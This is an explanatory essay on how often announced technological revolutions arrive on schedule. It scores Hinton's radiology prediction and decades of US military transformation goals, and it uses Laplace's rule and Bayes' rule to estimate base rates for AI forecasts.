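# How Often Announced Technological Revolutions Arrive on Schedule, and What That Means for AI Forecasts

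## What a base rate is, and what counts as arriving on schedule

An announced revolution is a public claim that a technology will soon change a whole field of activity. Researchers, officials, companies and consultants have made such claims for decades about warfare, transport, energy and, since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the claims named dates that have since passed, so they can be compared with what happened. That comparison can help readers decide how much weight to give forecasts that AI is about to transform the economy. The record is mixed. Military planners repeatedly promised to transform warfare and fell short, while AI gained abilities sooner than many recent forecasts predicted.

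Even a famous claim takes some care to score. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" in five years or less. (Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.) He then added that it might take ten.

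People who have since judged this claim have interpreted it in different ways. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, lists it as due in 2021 and incorrect, because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. A contributor to an online forum, in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton*, took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could replace radiologists completely, legal requirements aside. According to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Hinton later said that he was referring only to image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not on direction.

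To settle which of them is right, we have to specify what was supposed to happen, by when, and at which level. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI will do the diagnostic task from his prescription to stop training radiologists. The prescription follows only if diagnosis makes up most of the job, but it takes about a third of a radiologist's time. As for when, Hinton gave two dates, five years apart. Specifying the level requires defined terms.

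### Three levels of arrival

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages that forecasters of advanced AI tend to treat as one. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, most likely inside the company that developed it. "Operational deployment" is when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. "Societal transformation onset" is when it begins to significantly affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. For short, these are capability (the technology works), deployment (it is widely used) and transformation (it has changed results across the field or the economy).

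Factory electrification shows how far apart the three can be. Electric motors worked before most manufacturers had any, and productivity across US manufacturing didn't rise until two to four decades after the first factories installed them. Suppose an engineer had predicted at the time of those first installations that electricity would remake industry within ten years. Ten years later, a critic could have pointed to flat output per worker and a defender to working motors, and both would have been factually correct. Sarma and colleagues see the same pattern in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the gaps need not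 be as long for AI, since companies can distribute software almost instantly.

The strongest evidence of AI's capability in radiology is recent. In September 2026, researchers from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital published RADAR, the first single model to recognise 146 conditions across 18 structures in the abdomen. *RADAR* reports that the model was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations and their accompanying reports. *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that when the model and 26 radiologists read scans of the same 300 patients, the model did better on average than 23 of the radiologists. The test covered one part of the body and one type of scan, and a doctor in a clinic would also have the patient's history and laboratory results.

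Deployment is harder to date, because approval is a poor measure of use. By 2024 US regulators had approved nearly 1,000 medical devices that use AI, at least 76% of them for radiology, but the resident who gave those figures in The New Republic had only one rudimentary AI package at work. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes radiologists increasingly reading scans with software that flags abnormalities, measures tumours and moves urgent cases up the queue.

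As for transformation, AI has changed radiology but so far has not shrunk the profession. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10% in ten years. Some of the reasons are unrelated to how well AI reads scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made imaging cheaper and faster, which has helped increase the number of scans doctors order.

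### The on-schedule rule

The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it names. A predicted event arrives on schedule if it happens by that date or no more than 30% of the forecast horizon after it. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 has a ten-year horizon and a three-year margin, so the event is on schedule if it happens by the end of 2013. The margin is just under four months for a one-year forecast and fifteen years for a fifty-year forecast. It grows with the horizon because distant events are harder to date precisely than near ones.

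The 30% margin is a convention, and a stricter one would count some near misses as failures. It comes from Mullins (2018). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* applied it on both sides of the date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The one-sided rule suits announced revolutions better, since a claim that something will happen soon is still true if it happens sooner. But early arrivals should be counted separately. A forecaster who named 2040 for something that happened in 2022 met the deadline but was still badly wrong, and anyone who relied on that date had eighteen years less to prepare than they thought.

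The score for Hinton's claim depends on the deadline and on what he meant. Counting from November 2016, as the forum contributor does, the five-year date is November 2021, with grace until May 2023, and the ten-year date is November 2026, with grace until November 2029. If he meant that one model would read a whole abdominal CT scan better than most radiologists, the claim missed the five-year date by a wide margin and met the ten-year date with about two months to spare. If he meant that the profession would no longer be needed, the claim missed the five-year date, and the ten-year result stays open until late 2029. The archive's verdict of "incorrect" is fair for the five-year date on either reading, but the archive reached it by counting radiologists, and Hinton's words, "do better than radiologists", sound more like a claim about capability.

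### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an event happened. If 30 of 100 past claims of some kind came true on schedule, the base rate for that kind of claim is 30%.

A base rate depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses to compare with the present one. For Hinton's claim, the reference class could be all dated forecasts about AI, forecasts that a machine would replace a profession, or forecasts that software would match experts at a visual task. These classes would probably give quite different rates, and people disagree about which past cases are a fair comparison for today's AI.

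Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own details and causes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues popularized these terms in work on why people who plan projects so often finish late, which happens because they think through the steps in front of them and neglect to ask how long such projects usually take.

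Hinton took an inside view when he argued that a program would overtake doctors because it can learn from far more scans than any doctor will see in a lifetime. Gans found this compelling when he heard it. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors later looked into what radiologists do and listed five roles that would stay with people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. That was also an inside view, but a better one because it covered more of the job. People who hold an inside view can't see what it leaves out. A base rate carries some information about such omissions, because past forecasters also left things out, and this affected how their forecasts turned out.

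### Why a list of failures is not a rate

A collection of failed predictions can't show how often predictions fail, because it leaves out the denominator, the total number of predictions people made. Suppose an archive holds all 40 of a group's failed predictions. If the group made 50 predictions in total, 10 came true and the success rate is 20%. If it made 400, then 360 came true and the success rate is 90%.

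People also don't collect forecasts at random. A confident expert who was wrong about a whole profession makes a good story, but hardly anyone records a correct forecast that a component would get somewhat cheaper. Writers also choose examples to support their views. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser complains that authors who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while those who doubt it list a few disasters.

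Some of the skew in a collection of forecasts is there before anyone collects them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) identifies two sources in AI forecasts. People who are optimistic about a field are more likely to become experts in it, and predictions of early dates are more likely to be published than predictions of late ones. Even a fair sample of published predictions would therefore lean towards earlier dates than people in the field privately believed.

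The remedy is to settle the list of predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, running to 2050. Brooks (2019), the first yearly review, leaves the original post unedited and scores the predictions in a separate column. Every prediction stays in the denominator, however it turns out.

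A complete list of forecasts can still mislead if the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser's example is a prediction that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A forecaster could make many such predictions and score close to 100%. Vague forecasts cause a different problem, because scorers usually have to discard them. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. If the grandest claims are also the vaguest, discarding them leaves a sample of modest ones.

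Even with a good denominator, judging how far to trust a forecaster's confidence requires knowing their calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely occur. A forecaster who is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each event a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each a 90% chance. Calibration therefore can't be scored without stated probabilities, and announcements of revolutions seldom include any. Hinton's "completely obvious" suggests a probability well above 90%, but that is a guess about what he meant.

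### Laplace's rule of succession

There have not been many announced revolutions of any one kind, and small records give silly rates. If none of four past claims came true on schedule, the raw base rate is zero. Taken literally, that makes success on the fifth attempt impossible, which is far more than four cases can establish. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

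(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record turns 0 successes in 4 into an estimate of 1/6, or about 17%. For 0 in 20, the estimate is 1/22, or under 5%. For 3 in 4, it is 4/6, or 67%, compared with a raw rate of 75%. The adjustment has a large effect on short records and almost none on long ones.

The formula follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, independently of the others, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. Four failures in a row have probability (1 − p)⁴, so after seeing them we weight each possible p by that amount, which favours low values. The estimate for the fifth trial is the weighted average of p, which is the integral of p(1 − p)⁴ from 0 to 1 (1/30) divided by the integral of (1 − p)⁴ over the same range (1/5). The result is 1/6.

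Both assumptions can fail. With no record at all, the rule gives 1/2, which is much too high for an arbitrary claim that some invention will remake the economy. The trials also may not be separate. If the four failed claims were one idea that its promoters relaunched under four names, the record is closer to one failure than to four. Counting them as one failure doubles the estimate, from 1/6 to 1/3.

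### Bayes' rule in odds form

Laplace's rule turns a record into a starting probability, using the outside view alone. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the way to bring in evidence about the case at hand. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5. The rule is

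posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the prior is the 1/6 from the four failed claims, and the developers of a fifth technology now demonstrate a working system to outsiders. Suppose also that such demonstrations happen in 80% of cases where the claim comes true on schedule and in 20% of cases where it does not. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so odds of 1 to 5 become 4 to 5, and the probability rises from 17% to 4/9, about 44%. With a prior of 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2), the same evidence would give odds of 4 to 2, a probability of 67%. The way past cases are counted therefore still matters after good evidence comes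 in.

Evidence that is almost as likely to appear when a claim is false as when it is true barely changes the claim's probability. If a famous expert vouches for the technology in 90% of the cases that succeed and 75% of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 17% chance of success rises to 19%.

Most mistakes with the rule come from counting something twice. Ten newspaper articles about one demonstration are one piece of evidence, and multiplying by 4 for each article would make almost anything look certain. Double counting is harder to notice when it involves the reference class. If the four past claims also came with working demonstrations and failed anyway, the prior of 1/6 already reflects demonstrations, and the new demonstration should not raise it.

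## Military transformation concepts from the 1980s to 2026

Promoters in defence planning often relaunch one failed idea under several names, which makes Laplace's rule unreliable. Since the 1980s officers and officials, most of them American, have repeatedly announced that computers, sensors and guided weapons were about to change how armies fight, and new leaders have often renamed the idea. The few announcements that included a number and a date deserve the most weight, because anyone can check them.

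### From the Soviet General Staff to Joint Vision 2020

In the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists began discussing a coming military revolution. They believed the twentieth century had already seen two, one built on motor vehicles and aircraft and another on nuclear missiles. They expected precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command to bring a third. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that conventional weapons would become at least ten times more destructive and come close to weapons of mass destruction in effect.

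*The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011) describes how the idea spread to Washington. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank, had concluded by 1987 that the Soviets were right. In January 1991, while American aircraft were hitting Iraqi targets with laser-guided bombs, he asked an Army officer, Andrew Krepinevich, to study this "military-technical revolution". The study began to circulate in 1992, and in July 1993 Marshall began calling its subject the revolution in military affairs (RMA) instead.

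Marshall favoured the change because he expected technology to be the least important part of a mature revolution, which would need new ways of operating and often new organisations. Krepinevich (1994) likewise wrote that an RMA occurs when new technologies, new operational concepts and reorganised forces together alter the character of conflict, often by making armed forces ten or more times as effective. By this definition, an RMA arrives only at the level of transformation, and a more accurate bomb on its own is only a capability. Others used the term more loosely. Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that throughout the 1990s talk of an RMA outpaced real change in how the services organised and fought.

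In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, wrote in *Joint Vision 2010* that by 2010 they should be able to fight the most intense operations by using information superiority to achieve "massed effects in other ways" than by massing troops. The Air Force went further in 1997, claiming that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would be possible to find, track and target anything of consequence on the surface of the Earth in near real time.

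Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, disputed both claims in the Brookings Institution's *Beware the "RMA'nia!"* Computers were improving quickly, but the Joint Chiefs' plan also depended on missile defence, armour, engines and sensors, which were not. Major weapon systems usually took more than a decade to acquire, so he thought the vision for 2010 already looked doomed to fall far short. He illustrated the limits of sensors with Mogadishu, where US forces in 1992–94 located only about 2 of 60 mortars fast enough to destroy them. O'Hanlon took an inside view, as the Joint Chiefs did, but his worked better because it included the technologies that were improving slowly.

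In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed the next concept, network-centric warfare. They expected networked forces with a shared picture of the battlefield to act faster than their enemies, but gave no date. In 2000, the Joint Chiefs replaced *Joint Vision 2010* with *Joint Vision 2020*, ten years before the first document's target date. The new document's larger promise was "full spectrum dominance", meaning that US forces would prevail in any kind of conflict.

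### Goals with a number and a date

The clearest test is a pair of targets Congress set for unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. In May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to aim for one-third of deep-strike aircraft (those that attack targets far behind enemy lines) to be unmanned within 10 years, and one-third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The committee added $246.3 million to speed up the technology. Congress passed the targets into law that October with the dates 2010 and 2015, though the law, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes, describes them only as "a goal of the Armed Forces".

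The Air Force had 161 Predators and 54 Reapers in January 2012, according to AIN's *New Report Reviews Pentagon's UAS Plans* (2012). Both are slow, propeller-driven aircraft that survive only where the enemy has weak air defences, so they could not do the job Congress had in mind. The Pentagon had been developing a stealthy jet that might have done it, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System, but in a 2006 review it restructured that programme and turned to a carrier-based aircraft instead. In the same review, the department said that about 45% of the "future" long-range strike force would be unmanned, according to Weatherington's summary in *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (2006). This was a larger share than the original goal, but it had no target year. Even with a 30% margin, the deadline for the original goal passed at the end of 2013 with no unmanned jet bomber in service.

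Lack of money does not explain the missed goal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) puts Pentagon spending on unmanned aircraft at $284 million in 2000 and $3.3 billion in 2010. The money bought many aircraft, mostly for reconnaissance. The House Intelligence Committee counted more than 7,500 in 2012, up from 167 in 2002, and put them at a third of all military aircraft. Figures on the legal site Lawfare, 7,494 unmanned aircraft and 10,767 with crews, put the share at 41%. Either share would have met the Pentagon's goal if it had covered all aircraft instead of only those for deep strike.

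The Army missed the target of making one-third of its ground vehicles unmanned. *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* (Defense Daily) reports that the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, conceded before the deadline that the target would not be met. She said the Army had found robots useful for jobs such as neutralising roadside bombs, but one-third was "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult. In mid-2020, at the end of the margin, the Army was still experimenting with prototypes.

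Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, called his programme "transformation". He set up an Office of Force Transformation under Cebrowski and had the services write plans for becoming lighter, faster and better networked. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), the strategist Colin Gray calls transformation the "follow-on magic concept" to the RMA.

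The Army's version centred on Future Combat Systems. *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (Feickert, 2005) describes a plan for 18 manned and unmanned systems on one communications network, which would replace the M-1 Abrams tank, among other systems. The Army first planned to have a working brigade around 2010, then moved the date to about 2014, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme in 2009. Scales (2018), in *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, puts the loss at $18 billion. Robert Scales, a retired general, led Army After Next, the 1990s study of war in 2025 that gave rise to the programme. He still thinks its ideas were right and blames "early lock", by which he means that the Army settled on designs around 2000, before the technologies were ready. Most of those technologies matured about twelve years later, after the programme had been cancelled.

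Planners at US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for transformation, promoted effects-based operations. This meant choosing targets for their effect on the enemy's whole system, such as its power supply or leadership, rather than destroying its forces one by one. In 2002 the command ran a large war game, Millennium Challenge, to test the new concepts. As Watts recounts, the opposing side, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, launched a surprise attack with the weapons that analysts expected Iran to have by 2007, and sank sixteen American ships. In 2008 the command's new head, General James Mattis, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations. By March 2011, when Krepinevich testified to Congress (*Joint Concept Development and Experimentation*, 2011), the Pentagon had decided to close the command.

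When *Joint Vision 2020* reached its target year, Andrew Bacevich, a historian and former Army officer, gave it a clear failing grade in *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, published in The American Conservative. He argues that the Joint Chiefs counted on information technology to eliminate surprise and ignored history, politics and culture. The march to Baghdad in 2003 looked like the vision in action, but within weeks the conflict had become a long war of attrition. Bacevich allows one excuse, that the wars began before the services had put the vision into practice.

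Raska, in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, sorts the period up to this point into five waves. Soviet theorists developed the idea in the early 1980s, American strategists adapted it in the early 1990s, technology enthusiasts took over the debate later that decade, and defence transformation followed in the early 2000s. In the fifth wave, from 2005, critics turned on the whole idea as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly. Raska finds that none of the waves fully met its aims, because the ambitions nearly always exceeded the technology, organisation and budgets of the time. Actual change was mostly incremental, with digital equipment fitted to existing weapons. Because the fifth wave was a loss of faith and promised nothing, the list supports a base rate of 0 in 4 at most, not 0 in 5.

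### From the Third Offset to the AI plans of 2025–26

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched an initiative that became known as the Third Offset. The name referred to two earlier periods when the United States used technology to offset larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision weapons and stealth. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, argued that teams of people and intelligent machines would restore the American lead over China and Russia. Neither man gave a date for this, and use of the name declined after Work left in 2017.

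The Army adopted multi-domain operations in 2018, meaning the coordinated use of land, air, sea, space and cyberspace to break through an enemy's long-range defences. It aimed to have a force capable of this by 2028 and fully ready by 2035. Around 2019 the Pentagon began promoting Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), in which software would take data from every service's sensors and pass each target to the best-placed weapon. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced a first usable version in February 2024, but the full system has no firm completion date.

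Hicks also made the most checkable promise since 2000. In August 2023 she announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds. Reaching thousands by March 2026 would still have counted as on schedule, but by then the Pentagon had moved the work to a new group, so it is hard to tell which later deliveries belong to Replicator.

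Current plans again set dates. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "Army Transformation" that was to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 and AI-driven command and control in theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial AI models to about three million staff, and in January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Giving a whole workforce access to chatbots is a kind of deployment, but it is little evidence of how the Army would fight. Under the 30% rule, the 2026 goal stays open until mid-2027 and the 2027 goal until autumn 2028.

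Raska (2021) gave reasons an AI wave might do better than its predecessors. The United States faces a peer competitor, China, for the first time in decades, and much of the technology now comes from commercial firms rather than arms makers. AI may also shape decisions in war, whereas earlier systems mostly informed human decision-makers. The commercial argument is weaker than it looks. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that Gray described the RMA in 1996 as largely dependent on commercial technology and concluded that rivals would copy it quickly. Competition with China is a more convincing difference because it gives the Pentagon a reason to finish what it starts.

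### Three ways to count

The table puts the cases in order of announcement. For dated goals, the year in brackets is when the 30% margin ends.

| Concept or goal | Announced by | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military-technical revolution | Soviet theorists, 1970s–80s | Conventional weapons approach nuclear ones in effect | No date | Passed to the US under a new name |
| RMA | Marshall, 1993 | New technology, concepts and organisations change warfare | No date | Guided weapons spread; organisations changed little |
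| *Joint Vision 2010* | Joint Chiefs, 1996 | Effects of mass without massed troops | 2010 (early 2015) | Missed, though open to dispute |
| Finding any target on Earth | Air Force, 1997 | Track and target anything of consequence | 2025 (2034) | Open |
| Network-centric warfare | Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998 | Networked forces outpace any enemy | No date | Networks spread; the name lapsed |
| *Joint Vision 2020* | Joint Chiefs, 2000 | Full spectrum dominance | 2020 (end of 2026) | Missed |
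| Unmanned deep-strike aircraft | Congress, 2000 | One-third of the fleet | 2010 (2013) | Missed |
| Unmanned ground combat vehicles | Congress, 2000 | One-third of the fleet | 2015 (mid-2020) | Missed |
| Transformation | Rumsfeld, 2001 | A lighter, faster, networked force | No date | Lost support from 2005 |
| Effects-based operations | Joint Forces Command, early 2000s | Win by disabling the enemy's system | No date | Dropped in 2008 |
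| Future Combat Systems | Army, 2003 | 18 linked systems | About 2010, then 2014 | Cancelled in 2009 |
| Third Offset | Hagel, 2014 | Restored lead over China and Russia | No date | Name faded after 2017 |
| Multi-domain operations | Army, 2018 | A force capable of them | 2028 (2031) | Open |
| JADC2 | Pentagon, about 2019 | Every sensor linked to the best weapon | No firm date | First version in 2024 |
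| Replicator | Hicks, 2023 | Thousands of autonomous systems | August 2025 (March 2026) | Missed; hundreds by the date |
| AI-driven command | Hegseth, 2025 | In use at major Army headquarters | 2027 (autumn 2028) | Open |

Six dated goals have run out of time: the two Joint Visions, the two targets for unmanned fleets, Future Combat Systems and Replicator. This counts *Joint Vision 2020*, although its margin has a few weeks left. None of the six arrived on schedule, so Laplace's rule gives the next such goal a 1/8 chance, or about 13%, of doing so.

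Counting by concept gives seven cases: the military-technical revolution, the revolution in military affairs (RMA), network-centric warfare, transformation, effects-based operations, the Third Offset and Replicator. Most had no target date, so the test is whether the promised change had happened by the time leaders dropped or renamed the concept. It had not happened in any of the seven cases. Under Laplace's rule of succession, 0 successes in 7 cases gives an estimated success rate of 1/9, or 11%.

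Finally, the names may all stand for one claim, that information technology and precision weapons will soon transform war. In that case there has been one trial, which failed, and the rule gives 1/3, or 33%.

These counts are strict, and they depend as much on the level of arrival required as on the grouping. Guided weapons and military networks did come into wide use, so a lenient scorer who accepted deployment as arrival could credit *Joint Vision 2010* among the dated goals, and the military-technical revolution, the RMA and network-centric warfare among the concepts.

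| Way of counting | Cases | Chance for the next claim, strict scoring | Chance for the next claim, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| By dated goal | 6 | 13% (0 successes) | 25% (1 success) |
| By concept | 7 | 11% (0 successes) | 44% (3 successes) |
| As one repeated claim | 1 | 33% (0 successes) | 67% (1 success) |

The estimated on-schedule rate ranges from 11% to 67% for the same history, depending on how the cases are counted and scored. Under strict scoring, every raw rate is zero, and the estimates differ only because the history can be counted as one failure or as seven, and one failure is much weaker evidence.

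The seven failures were connected, which makes them weaker evidence than seven separate failures would be. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001), the Department of Defense put unmanned combat aircraft and the Army's future combat programme in a single project and tied it to the law that set the one-third goals. Cancelling Future Combat Systems also removed the main way to meet the ground-vehicle goal, so a single decision produced two of the six misses. Cebrowski brought network-centric warfare into Rumsfeld's transformation office. *Joint Vision 2020* revised *Joint Vision 2010*, and both depended on the same slow progress in sensors and armour.

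A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If any two of n cases have correlation ρ (0 if their outcomes are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), the n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the six dated goals are worth 6/2, or 3, independent trials, and Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth about 1.7, and the estimate is 27%. The value of ρ is a matter of judgement, but given how many people, programmes and assumptions these goals shared, a value near zero is hard to defend.

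The list is also a weak sample because it leaves out modest plans that worked. Scales points to the Stryker brigade of 1999, which put an existing wheeled vehicle into light infantry units and proved valuable in Iraq, but nobody announced it as a revolution. Laplace's rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, while each relaunch had better chips and sensors than the one before. Single systems had a mixed record too. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) found that 13 of 30 unmanned systems from a 2009 survey were in service seven years later.

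### Why the names keep changing

Money is the most obvious reason. Advocates of the RMA wanted the Pentagon to spend more on research and new equipment and less on keeping current forces ready, and a new concept helps justify this. When the Department of Defense sought funds for technology demonstrations, it described the resulting advances as critical to supporting *Joint Vision 2020*. Scales complains that every year or two a "cosmic slogan" turns into a strategy and then an office, because officials want to finish the thinking quickly and get a budget line started. Tomes writes that as budgets fell in the 1990s, few senior leaders would admit that a programme was outdated, since that invited cuts. It was safer to describe the old programme in the new vocabulary. Bacevich noticed that the photographs in *Joint Vision 2020* show aircraft carriers, tanks and single-seat fighters, all long-established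 types of weapon.

Leadership turnover also contributed to missed dates. Rumsfeld, Hagel, Hicks and Hegseth each introduced their own label, and successors gain little by completing a predecessor's program. The people who made a promise had usually left by the time it fell due, and nobody lost a career over a missed date. John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2000, left the Senate in January 2009, before either of the committee's target dates. The Joint Chiefs replaced *Joint Vision 2010* ten years before its target date, so it was never judged against its goals while it was still official policy.

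Gray's more charitable explanation is that the idea of revolutionary change appeals to American culture and that planners fear a rival will achieve it first. That fear is reasonable even when the forecast is wrong, which may be why the idea has persisted despite so many failures.

### The case that the revolution came late

Precision strike did mature. Watts reports that US and allied aircraft used more than 230,000 munitions in the 1991 war against Iraq, 92% of them unguided. In 2003 they used fewer than 28,000, about 65% of them guided. The number of guided weapons was therefore about 18,000 in both wars, while the number of unguided ones fell from about 212,000 to about 10,000. A Pentagon advisory panel estimated after 1991 that guided weapons were twelve to twenty times as effective per target destroyed, in line with Ogarkov's tenfold prediction.

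Krepinevich and Marshall, who did most to bring the idea to Washington, did not accept this as proof. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Krepinevich wrote that it was premature to say the revolution had arrived. He argued that the Iraqi army had fought in a way that German generals of 1940 would have recognised, and that American advisers had used air power to similar effect in Vietnam in 1972. Marshall compared progress with the years between the world wars, when armies learned to use tanks and aircraft. In 1993 he placed the US military at about 1922. In 2008 he said it was still "not at 1930", because it had never faced an enemy with precision weapons of its own. At a workshop in 2009, one participant agreed on the facts but measured progress by the growth in guided munitions, and put it in the early 1960s.

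The war in Ukraine is the test that Marshall was waiting for, because both sides have precision weapons in large numbers. Wirtz regards its drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. He cites Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who wrote in 2024 that a simple drone can cost $500 and that ten of them can immobilise a $10 million tank. They also wrote that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war. In *From Revolution to Reality*, an article promoting a book on the subject, Laird (2026) argues that the RMA failed as its theorists described it, but that unmanned systems then made precision strike far more widely available. He attributes the change to people in the field who improvised with commercial parts.

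Army After Next also looks better in hindsight. Scales invited readers to grade its ten themes for 2025, and several describe the front in Ukraine well: constant surveillance from unmanned aircraft, precision weapons in the hands of the smallest units, and dispersed forces in place of continuous lines. Others do not fit. The study's first recommendation was to make forces light enough to move mainly by air, but Russia's helicopter assault on an airfield in February 2022 failed to open the way to Kyiv.

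Sceptics see less change. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, has long argued that conventional warfare has not had a single revolutionary period since 1918. In 2023 he extended the argument to Ukraine, where he found tank losses and the results of offensives comparable with those of the world wars. Drones have since come to cause most of the losses, which weakens his case, though the slow, costly advances he described have continued. Wirtz thinks it is too early to judge. He notes reports that drones work better alongside artillery, which suppresses jamming and air defences, and he can imagine a well-equipped force breaking through before drones have much effect. He also cites a harsher verdict from Jakub Jajcay, who fought in Ukraine and wrote in 2025 about why small piloted attack drones disappoint. Gray argues more generally that every revolutionary change in warfare sets off a search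 for antidotes, which eventually succeeds.

Even if drones are a revolution, they are not the one promised in the 1990s. The RMA's advocates expected quick, decisive American victories, but cheap precision weapons have helped produce a war of attrition between Russia and Ukraine. Whether a drone revolution in the 2020s would be on schedule depends on which forecast we use. It would be late for *Joint Vision 2010*, whose margin ended in early 2015. But Watts mentions a 1996 study by Michael Vickers of how war might change by 2015–2025. The margin on that forecast lasts until 2034, so the revolution would be on time.

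## Technology forecasts scored after their date had passed

A single forecast is weak evidence, since Ukraine's drones were late by one forecast and on time by another. Several researchers have scored every item on lists of technology forecasts once the date had passed or nearly passed. In the larger studies, success rates range from 14% to 87%, and some individual futurists score below that range. Most of the difference comes from what the scorers counted as success.

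### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

Michael O'Hanlon, who expected *Joint Vision 2010* to fall far short, published his own forecast in 2000. Advocates of a revolution in military affairs often cited Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every 18 to 24 months, and argued that rockets, ground vehicles and other equipment were starting to improve at a similar pace. To check this, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 kinds and estimated how far each would advance by 2020. According to his *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, he started from basic physics, read the engineering literature, and then took his estimates to experts, some of them at the weapons laboratories. Physics alone ruled out some popular ideas, such as new sensors that would make the oceans transparent, because almost no electromagnetic radiation travels more than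 100 to 200 metres through water.

He gave each technology one of three grades. "Moderate" meant that performance would improve by a few per cent to roughly 20 per cent. "High" meant an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant that the technology would do important battlefield jobs that nobody could yet attempt. He graded only computer hardware and computer software "revolutionary". He graded eight technologies "high" and nineteen "moderate".

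In 2018 he graded the list again and gave himself an A-minus. He kept both "revolutionary" grades but changed all eight "high" grades, raising robotics to "revolutionary" and lowering the other seven to "moderate": sensors for chemical and for biological agents, communication by radio and by laser, and biological, nonlethal and radio-frequency weapons. He kept seventeen of the nineteen "moderate" grades and raised the other two, radar and missiles, to "high".

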